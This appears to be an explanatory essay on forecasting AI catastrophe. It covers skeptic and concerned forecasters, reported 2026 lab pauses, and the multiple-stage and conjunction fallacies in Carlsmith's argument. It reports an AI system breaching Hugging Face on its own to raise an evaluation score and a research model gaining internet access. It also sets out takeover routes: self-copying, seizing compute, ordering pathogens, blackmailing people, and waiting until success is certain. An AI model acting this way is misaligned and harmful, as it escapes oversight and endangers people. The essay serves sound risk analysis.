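The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put a lot of trust in how society would react. One of them, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, thought that humans act like an immune system and will respond if an AI does something bad, so James would not take one harmful event as a sign of much worse to come. Other skeptics expected testers and hackers to expose the faults of any AI system that mattered. They also thought that governments usually regulate effectively. One example in the discussions was self-driving cars, which regulators had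 slowed down.

The concerned participants answered that regulation tends to arrive years after the first problems. They saw nuclear weapons and climate change as discouraging precedents, since the world has come close to nuclear war several times and has responded weakly to warming. The nuclear record can support either side, though, because more countries have the bomb than in 1950 but nobody has used one in war since 1945.

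They also worried about competition. A company may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe if it sees a much larger chance of getting rich, because it keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger. Suppose ten companies each accept a 2% risk, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Despite their faith in society, the skeptics expected less regulation than the concerned participants did on most of the study's policy questions. The exception was a question about AI regulation that participants considered for about an hour. The median skeptic gave a probability of 50%, and the median concerned participant gave 36%. The table shows each group's median probabilities for some of the events they considered more briefly.

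| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| The US puts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies into practice | 65% | 15% |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI development for at least six months | 5% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% |

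The last row may explain the others. The immune system James describes reacts to harm, and the skeptics expected little harm by 2030, so they could doubt that these measures would come so soon and still trust people to act if AI became visibly dangerous. The concerned participants expected mandatory testing but doubted that it would be enough. Their median estimate of the risk was 21% whether or not the government required testing.

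More recent forecasts suggest that a warning shot is likely, meaning a harmful AI event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. If it does happen by then, both experts and superforecasters see a 50% chance of it by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For the median expert, that works out at

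0.62 × 0.50 = 31% by 2035

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% by 2031

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction from AI than experts did, but here their probability was slightly higher than the experts'. So they seem to doubt that serious harm from AI will grow into something far worse, but not that the harm will happen.

People could also draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. The panel most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. If a power grid fails because an AI misreads its sensors, the obvious remedy is to make the AI more reliable, which would not address the risk from agents that hide their aims.

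The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

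On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models. It shows that a government can act quickly against a leading company's product, although an export control limits who can use a model without changing its aims.

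### The warning paradox

James gave a low forecast partly because AI safety researchers gave high ones, since worried researchers work hard on a problem and may solve it. The researchers may have given high forecasts partly because people like James seemed too relaxed. James found it "interesting (and perhaps unwise)" to be more confident in the researchers' progress than they were themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows how worry can lower the risk. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody worries about it. The more risk people believe in, the more they do, and if everyone believes the figure is 20%, they eliminate the danger. With f as the forecast that everyone believes,

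risk = 20% × (1 − 5f)

A forecast of zero leads to a risk of 20%, and a forecast of 20% leads to a risk of zero. The only forecast that is still correct once everyone believes it is 10%:

20% × (1 − 5 × 0.10) = 10%

In this example, a forecaster who persuades everyone that the risk is 20% will help prevent the catastrophe, then look foolish because it didn't happen. A forecaster who says the risk is 0% will be right only as long as most people disagree and act to prevent the catastrophe.

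This makes past false alarms difficult to interpret. Blake, the skeptic from the earlier example, listed the Y2K computer bug among predicted disasters that never came. But programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, and it is hard to say how much damage their repairs prevented.

The paradox is only reassuring if worry leads to measures that work. Someone could accept everything James said about human reactions and still think universal alarm would cut the risk only from 20% to 15%, because frightened governments would pass the wrong laws or companies would race anyway.

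### What companies and governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a first, rough test of whether people would lose control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an AI system acted on its own to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

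Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work and that Amodei has asked Congress for rules.

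By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

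A skeptic can reasonably see this as the early stage of an adequate response. OpenAI halted some of its most valuable work over a limited failure and resumed with stricter controls. Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong. Both companies slowed down even though the race between developers was supposed to make that impossible. Politicians are discussing powers to block models while the Singapore Consensus still assesses the AI systems involved as incapable of taking control.

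The main objection is that the pauses gained very little time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when a country, or the world, develops AIs above a specified level of capability. By that standard, Anthropic's delay achieved almost nothing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

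Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, because he is talking about how far the delay sets Anthropic back and they are estimating how much time it gains for the world. A company that gives up six weeks to gain everyone else three days has little reason to do so often. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, in which all the companies might be safer if they all slowed down, but each loses ground by slowing down alone.

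Anthropic has set a higher standard for a pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports the company's view that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. The November delay is some evidence against his view, but it was one company's decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but too ad hoc, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's newer controls may address part of his complaint.

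Legislation is slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it this month, they would start in mid-2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

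These events are good evidence that people notice small failures and react to them. They are much weaker evidence about whether the reaction would be enough, because both sides expected some reaction and disagreed about how effective it would be. The concerned participants had also said in advance that an enforced international pause of at least six months would lower their median estimate to 9%, compared with about 22% without one. The 2026 pauses were voluntary, much shorter and limited to one company at a time. An agent that hid its aims would also give people far less to react to than one that broke into another company's systems to get a better test score.

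### Whether AI could defeat the response

The skeptics thought a misaligned AI that tried to take over would face strong opposition. Humanity has a head start, and its armies, intelligence agencies and companies all want to survive. If AI improves gradually, the AI would also face other systems almost as capable, some with an interest in keeping existing institutions running. Stella, a concerned participant, named this as one of the skeptics' best arguments.

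Vincent, also concerned, replied that an AI would not have to be better than people at everything. One that was superhuman at finding security flaws and could copy itself might seize a lot of computing power, then get a pathogen made by ordering from automated laboratories or manipulating people. It wouldn't need robots if it could pay or blackmail humans to do the physical work. The concerned participants also expected a superintelligence to find methods that nobody can foresee, so it did little to reassure them that a skeptic couldn't think of one.

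The argument that AI could use methods people can't foresee is hard to answer or test. It is most convincing for AI far beyond human ability, but Carlsmith's premises also cover agents that only outperform the best humans at some important tasks. Familiar defences should be more effective against those agents.

The two sides spent much of their time on whether AI could kill everyone, because the study's definition of catastrophe required extinction or a nearly permanent collapse. Skeptics thought that a nuclear war or an engineered virus could kill 60% of humanity but would probably miss some people. Iqaluit, in the Canadian territory of Nunavut, for example, has nearly 10,000 residents and can be reached only by air or sea. About three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live in the countryside at a subsistence level. If only they survived, more than 7 million humans would remain.

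Seven million survivors would rule out extinction but perhaps not collapse, which the study defined partly as world output below $1 trillion a year. Each survivor would have to produce about $143,000 a year to reach that threshold. Wesley, a concerned participant, made a similar point to Blake, who replied that the survivors would have to stay that poor for a million years.

In another exchange, Flint, a skeptic, doubted that an AI would think killing all humans was worth the enormous effort. Pascal, on the concerned side, asked whether it would matter if the job took less than 0.1% of the AI's resources, and Flint agreed that it would. Pascal then estimated how much growth AI would have to bring about first. If world output grew by 15% a year for 30 years, it would end up about 66 times as large, and Pascal thought extermination would still take too many resources unless AI had also invented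 something radical. At 30% a year, output would end up about 2,600 times as large, and 0.1% would probably be enough. Their apparent disagreement about AI's motives was therefore partly about how rich and powerful AI would become.

Kim, another skeptic, saw a tension in the concerned side's story. A weak AI has the most reason to fear humans but would probably fail if it tried to exterminate them, while an AI strong enough to succeed has little reason to fear them. Pascal expected a capable AI to avoid this problem by waiting until it was certain of success.

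None of this weakens premise 5 much, because the premise requires only that people lose power. Villagers in Papua New Guinea could survive an AI takeover and have no say in anything that happened afterwards. To take control, an AI would have to defeat governments and armies, or make itself indispensable to them, but it could leave almost everyone else alone.

### How the gap changes with the outcome and the date

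Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme outcomes and later dates. In the table, "a wider set of harms" means AI causes extinction (deliberately, by accident or through human misuse), cuts the population below half its 2023 level, or brings median human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
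| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| A wider set of harms, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| The same, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.25 |
| The same, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |
| The same, at any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, the gap over the death of 60% of humanity is about two thirds as large as the gap over existential catastrophe:

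ln(32) / ln(167) ≈ 0.68

The difficulty of killing the last survivors, or of preventing them from recovering for a million years, might explain a third of the disagreement. The skeptics also think AI is very unlikely to kill most people this century. For the wider set of harms, the disagreement shrinks to 30% of its original size by 2100 and to 6% of its original size over a thousand years.

Many skeptics seem to accept that AI is dangerous and mainly dispute how soon and how severe the harm will be. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. James said that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. In the skeptics' median forecasts, serious harm is about four times as likely after 2100 as before, with a 12% chance in the 22nd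 century and a 20% chance later. These forecasts imply that the skeptics do not expect people to contain every new danger.

The two groups agree less about the long run than they appear to. The 40% and 30% come from subtracting each group's median for "none of these harms" from 100%. The skeptics' medians for the three separate periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, so their long-range numbers are only rough. The wider set also includes harms unrelated to misalignment. For example, the skeptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable by 2100, perhaps through a surveillance state, and the concerned participants gave 2%. The item closest to the misalignment argument was AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, for which the skeptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned participants' was 12%. Three of the eleven skeptics thought AI would never displace humans as the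 main force shaping the future.

### Whether losing control comfortably is a catastrophe

If AI systems took control permanently but treated people well, someone who cares only about how human lives go might prefer that world to this one. Someone who cares about what humanity could have become might still see a huge loss, because people could never again choose a different course. Others might think the AI systems' own lives and achievements have value, or that ruling people without their consent wrongs them even if the ruler is kind.

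The comfort would also last only as long as the AI systems chose to provide it. One concerned participant put the chance of a takeover without extinction at 10%. In some of these scenarios, people survive only until the AI has used up the Earth's resources, and in others it keeps them for trade with distant aliens. One skeptic, by contrast, expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power and, assuming it had absorbed human values from its training, would in most situations be upset if it didn't.

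The collaboration's survey could not distinguish between these views. The best outcome it listed was that people use powerful AI widely, the population does not fall by half, and median well-being is above 8 out of 10. The median country scored about 5.7 at the time. The median concerned participant gave this outcome a 38% chance and the median skeptic gave it 13.5%, so the concerned group was both more hopeful about AI and more afraid of it. But the description doesn't specify who is in charge, so some of that 38% could cover worlds in which people are content but have no power.

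A person's answer to premise 6 can greatly change their total. If Carlsmith replaced his own figure with 20%, the median answer from Good Judgment's AI experts in 2022, his total would fall from about 5% to 1.1% without any change in how he expects the machines to behave.

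## How multiplying stages can make a risk look too small

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the crowded early campaign and the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire to the collection of delegates and a final fight at the convention. He thought Trump had at best a 50% chance at each stage, which put the chance of surviving all six at no more than

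0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would survive the last two and win the nomination, which he did. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put the chance at about 74%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an outcome look too unlikely by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. If this mistake is common, Carlsmith's 5%, a product of six probabilities, could be too low, and so could the much lower totals that some of his reviewers reached the same way.

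### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

The most serious of the three errors Yudkowsky describes is estimating a later stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages have happened. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. But a Trump who reached that stage would already have survived scrutiny and beaten most of his rivals. Even people who know to make this assumption find it hard, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than living through one.

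People also avoid extreme probabilities. For the markets to be right in March, Trump needed something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning at the convention. Anyone who had given those figures in advance would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who knew the research on overconfidence. But if a forecaster never goes above 80%, the product of ten stages can't exceed 11% (0.8¹⁰), whatever the event is. Someone who wants an outcome to look unlikely can always lower the estimate further by adding another stage.

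The remaining error is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky didn't think this error mattered much to Silver's forecast, although Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight.

Silver himself instead blamed the lack of a formal statistical model, Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. His percentages were "subjective odds", and the modern nomination process, which dates only from 1972, offered too little data for anything better. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, thought that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond it. If Wang is right, Silver might have given Trump very low odds even without multiplying stages.

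Wang also mentions Silver's later view that 10–12% would have been a better starting estimate. Six stages at about 69% each multiply to 11%. By that standard, Silver was off by less than 20 percentage points at each stage, but by a factor of seven overall.

### Two kinds of world

An invented example shows how much damage the first error can do. A candidate has to win five contests in a row. Either the candidate has a rare hold on voters, with a 90% chance in each contest, or the early polls were a fad and the chance is only 20%. The two kinds of world are equally likely, and within each one the contests are independent. Seen from the start, the chance of winning any particular contest is

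0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

and multiplying five of these gives 0.55⁵ ≈ 5%. But the true chance of five wins is the average of the chances in the two worlds:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 29.5%

The naive answer is almost six times too low because each win is evidence that the candidate is strong. After one win, the chance that the candidate is strong rises from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, so the chance of winning the next contest rises too.

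| Contest | Chance that the candidate is strong, after winning all earlier contests | Chance of winning this contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 81.8% | 0.773 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.867 |
| 4 | 98.9% | 0.892 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 0.898 |

The figures in the last column multiply to 29.5%. By the fifth contest, the right figure to multiply by is about 0.90, even though that contest looks like a coin toss when judged from the start.

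A participant on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, offered a more extreme case. A jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, because if the first bean is blue, the rest are too. Multiplying a third by itself 100 times, as if the draws were independent, gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

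### Whether multiplying is a fallacy

The chain rule is a theorem, so it gives the right answer whenever the inputs are right. Another LessWrong participant coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the equation is false. They thought Yudkowsky and Soares had identified a real problem, but that it came from treating optional stages as required or failing to condition properly. In their view, too many people had learned the fallacy's name without looking for the actual mistake.

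Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that nothing had gone wrong earlier, as a footnote had explained. He said he had left out other routes to success because he considered them far less likely than the main one. He also denied wanting a low answer, saying he had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

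Kaufman admitted that in an early version, his categories for "other" failures had added up to a 75% chance that cryonics would fail for a reason he hadn't named. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb them. A comment below Yudkowsky's post shows why. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people. To allow for this properly, Kaufman would have had to reconsider nearly all of his later probabilities.

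Kaufman seems right that two examples, Silver's and his own, can't show whether the method usually helps or hurts. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015. The gap between 25% and 74% in March is better evidence of an error than Trump's victory is, because it tests the later probabilities separately, but it is only one case.

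As a counterexample, Kaufman offers the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps. If 30% of an online shop's visitors look at a product, 20% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, then 3% of visitors buy something. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly, though he gives no figures.

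A shop can measure each step of its sales funnel by counting, for example, how many people pay among those who have filled a basket. That rate already takes the earlier steps into account. Forecasters have no such data for worlds where misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. They have to imagine those worlds, and Yudkowsky expects people to make mistakes when they do.

### Whether survival is the long shot

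Soares made this criticism of Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, almost regardless of the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is close to the geometric mean of the two, which made Soares suspect that the number of premises had largely determined the answer.

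The coincidence is weak evidence, since a person could also arrive at 5% for good reasons. Carlsmith's probabilities also weren't all near 50%, and their geometric mean is 61%. Soares's test on himself is more interesting, because his quick answers to the three-premise version gave 77%, but his later answers to all six premises gave 69%. He took the difference as a sign that even he had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

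His deeper objection was about which side has to clear the hurdles. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so people survive if any one of them fails. Soares thought the argument could just as well run the other way. For example, humanity might need all of the following to reach 2070 alive:

- at least 20 years to prepare
- an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy
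- a research culture that deals with alignment competently.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers are not Soares's own estimates. He wanted anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe to do the same for the steps to survival, and then explain why the answers differ.

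Carlsmith had included a version of his argument that asked about good outcomes instead of bad ones, because people may feel that being properly skeptical means giving low probabilities. Soares replied that this did not answer his objection, because survival in that version still required only one of several things to go right. Moderate answers to six such questions push the chance of survival towards 63 in 64.

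Lifland made a similar complaint, that the premises draw attention away from the state of the whole world. He compared the problem to a board game, in which a good player works towards a position that is very likely to win. If humanity's winning position is very hard to reach, some of Carlsmith's premises should get very high probabilities, which many people are reluctant to give. Lifland put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%, somewhat above the product of his probabilities for the six premises.

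### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith found it helpful to think about survival as a series of requirements, but he doubted that people need all three of the things in Soares's example. They might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Let r be the chance of survival when at least one of the three is missing, and suppose that people certainly survive when all three are present. Then

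chance of survival = 22.5% + 77.5% × r

If r is zero, this gives Soares's 22.5%. If r is 50%, it gives 61%, and to reach 95%, r has to be about 94%. So choosing between six steps to catastrophe and three to survival doesn't settle much until someone has argued for a value of r.

He also thought that some arguments do need many unlikely things to happen. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it would be silly to refuse to multiply those probabilities. In his view, a good breakdown has only as many steps as the argument requires, and it treats any cause that several steps share as a separate premise. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should have asked about that directly.

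Carlsmith thought his premises were close to the minimum. Nearly any story in which AI takes power includes a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control, so he didn't think that routes his premises missed accounted for most of the risk. Even the three-premise version makes separate claims, and someone can reasonably be unsure about each. But he considered raising his probability for disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage and complete disempowerment might occur together more often than he had allowed.

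The rest of the disagreement is about what could connect the premises. The difficulty of alignment is a fact about technology, and Carlsmith saw little reason for it to depend on how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. He thought the most plausible connection was that if Yudkowsky turns out to be right about some of the premises, he may understand the subject better than his critics, which would make him more likely to be right about the others. Carlsmith made the same point about the shark. If you do win the lottery just before New Year's Day, you should take the person who predicted it much more seriously.

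Two of Carlsmith's reviewers show how large this effect can be. Take someone who thinks that either Lifland's six probabilities or Thorstad's are correct and can't decide between them. Lifland's multiply to 30% and Thorstad's to almost nothing, so this person's chance of catastrophe should be about 15%. But if they go through the premises one at a time and write down the midpoint of the two answers each time, they get

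0.70 × 0.55 × 0.376 × 0.60 × 0.403 × 0.965 ≈ 3.4%

For example, Lifland gave 80% for disempowerment and Thorstad 0.5%, so the midpoint is about 40%. But this stage arises only if alignment has proved hard, which Thorstad considered almost impossible, so the undecided person should side almost entirely with Lifland and give 80%. As with the five contests, the naive method is wrong by a large factor even though each answer looks like a sensible compromise.

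*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) considers this kind of correlation a much bigger problem than missed routes. Its author compared the reviewers' answers and found that people who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. For instance, a belief that technology advances in sudden jumps could make both alignment difficulty and disempowerment seem more likely. There were few reviewers, and the author warned readers to put almost no trust in the calculation. Correlated answers also don't show that anyone multiplied incorrectly, because each reviewer may have conditioned properly within their own view. The correlation matters most to someone who is unsure whose view to adopt.

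### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used a similar method in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five ways people might avoid catastrophe and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance of catastrophe still remaining |
|---|---|---|
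| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He thought Trump would very likely survive the later stages if he got through the first few, but a misaligned AI could still fail in several ways. The result also alarmed him, and he called a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control insane.

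Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused him of all three errors. The Bulldog had supported his moderate numbers partly with an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general sense of how often such claims turn out to be true. Harms answered with an example that overstates the risk instead. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in that year, and do the same for every other year of a century. Together, these 100 modest-sounding guesses imply a 63% chance of extinction (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

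Harms's most specific criticism was that the Bulldog had counted some of his evidence twice. The Bulldog's reasons for expecting sophisticated methods to work included shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. But that stage of the argument assumes ordinary training has already failed, so those techniques shouldn't offer much more hope. Harms later accepted that he had probably read "ordinary training" too narrowly and that the Bulldog may have meant current alignment methods in general. If anything, the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because it leaves fewer new methods to try.

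Harms suggested treating the two kinds of alignment as one stage with a 91% chance of success. The total stays the same, because two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%, but the Bulldog's confidence becomes much easier to see. A reader who accepts a 70% chance of success for each kind may hesitate to accept 91% for the two together.

The total depends heavily on the conditional figures. If better methods have a 40% chance of working after ordinary training fails, rather than 70%, the total doubles to 5.2%. If that failure also suggests that people are careless, and the chance of a successful shutdown falls from 60% to 30%, the total rises to 9.1%.

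In the rest of his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms argued that the single shutdown stage contains several requirements. The AI has to be advanced enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough to catch, and then people have to become frightened, shut it down and keep it banned everywhere until they solve alignment. He quoted the Bulldog's own calculation that five steps with an 80% chance each have about a one in three chance of all happening. The same objection applies to Harms's argument here, because the steps he listed are probably correlated. A government frightened enough to shut down an AI would also be more likely to support a ban.

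He also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, including misuse, a single rogue AI among many aligned ones, and a gradual loss of human influence. The Bulldog had estimated the risk of misuse separately, at 8%. That risk belongs in the total if the question is about every way AI could end in disaster, but not if it is only about misalignment.

A commenter on the review objected that the Bulldog should not have multiplied the five predictions because mistakes in them would be correlated. But if the later probabilities assume that the earlier ways out have failed, they already account for the correlation. Harms's complaint about double counting is stronger because he identifies a place where they don't account for it.

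### The same charge against arguments for doom

Pessimists can commit the fallacy too, by breaking survival into many requirements. Zack Davis made this point in a LessWrong dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the doubter Simplicia. Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful for people to correct. In Doomimir's view, developers might foresee most of these changes, but some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and one failure could be fatal.

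Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a project really has a 90% chance of success and someone divides it into 24 parts. If a cautious person gives each part a 95% chance and treats the parts as independent, the project seems to have only a 29% chance. To get back to 90%, they would have to give each part about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. She compares this reasoning to arguing that nobody could build an AI that makes enjoyable pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right all at once. Such systems exist, and they didn't need separate luck for each skill.

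The two-worlds calculation supports Simplicia. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI's training carries over well to new conditions, in which case each of the 24 solutions works 99.9% of the time. Otherwise each works half the time. A single solution then works about 75% of the time on average, and treating the solutions as independent gives 0.75²⁴, or about a 0.1% chance that all 24 work. The actual chance is about 49%, almost all of it from the world where training carries over well. Doomimir would need a reason to think that world unlikely before expecting near-certain failure, and counting the things that could go wrong doesn't provide one. In the dialogue, he responds to Simplicia's question only by calling it stupid.

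One reader of the dialogue objected to the comparison with pictures, pointing out that early image generators made terrible mistakes and that developers could fix them gradually because a bad picture does no harm. Simplicia's example therefore shows that many skills can improve together, but not that they will all work the first time failure matters.

Another participant suggested watching, in the meantime, whether developers prevent problems or only fix them after they happen. Developers who keep noticing problems only afterward are less likely to prevent the next one, however many they have fixed. There is somewhat more reason to hope that developers will prevent problems when the stakes are high if they regularly do so while the stakes are low.

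## How chaining plausible steps can make a risk look too large

If each of seven steps has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all seven happen is only 48%. A reader who agrees with each step may never multiply the probabilities, and may think the conclusion is likely because no step sounded wrong. People can also overestimate a risk by listing many routes to disaster and forgetting that the routes overlap. Both mistakes make the estimate too high, unlike the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes it too low.

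### Detail that makes a forecast more believable

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

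This is an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983) described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

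The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 others to rate how likely each statement was separately, on a nine-point scale. Even then, 82% gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When students chose which statement to bet on, the error rate fell to 56%. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, it was 36%. Expertise in the subject helped less, as practising physicians judged a rare symptom together with a typical one more likely than the rare symptom alone in 91% of direct comparisons.

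Tversky and Kahneman think people often judge how likely a description is by how well it fits their picture of a person or situation, rather than by how often it would be true. Including a plausible cause also makes a description seem more likely. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made this mistake when the age and the heart attack were about two unrelated men. People find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and the first probability, which is higher, seems to raise their answer.

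Stories about AI are full of causes of this sort. The vaccine company's agent in the earlier example rents computing power through a shell company. That detail makes a takeover easier to picture, but a takeover that involves a shell company is less likely than a takeover of any kind. Yudkowsky himself gave this warning in *Conjunction Fallacy*, which invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurists attach to predictions.

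Writing down a probability for each step and multiplying them gives some protection against overestimating the risk, because the product can't exceed the probability of any step. People don't do this naturally. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, most participants' answers looked more like a weighted average of the parts than a product, though memory aids helped. Counting cases also helps. For example, someone might ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures a company deploys the agent, and in how many of those the agent hides its aims. But a vivid story can still inflate the probabilities being multiplied.

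### Splitting a category into parts

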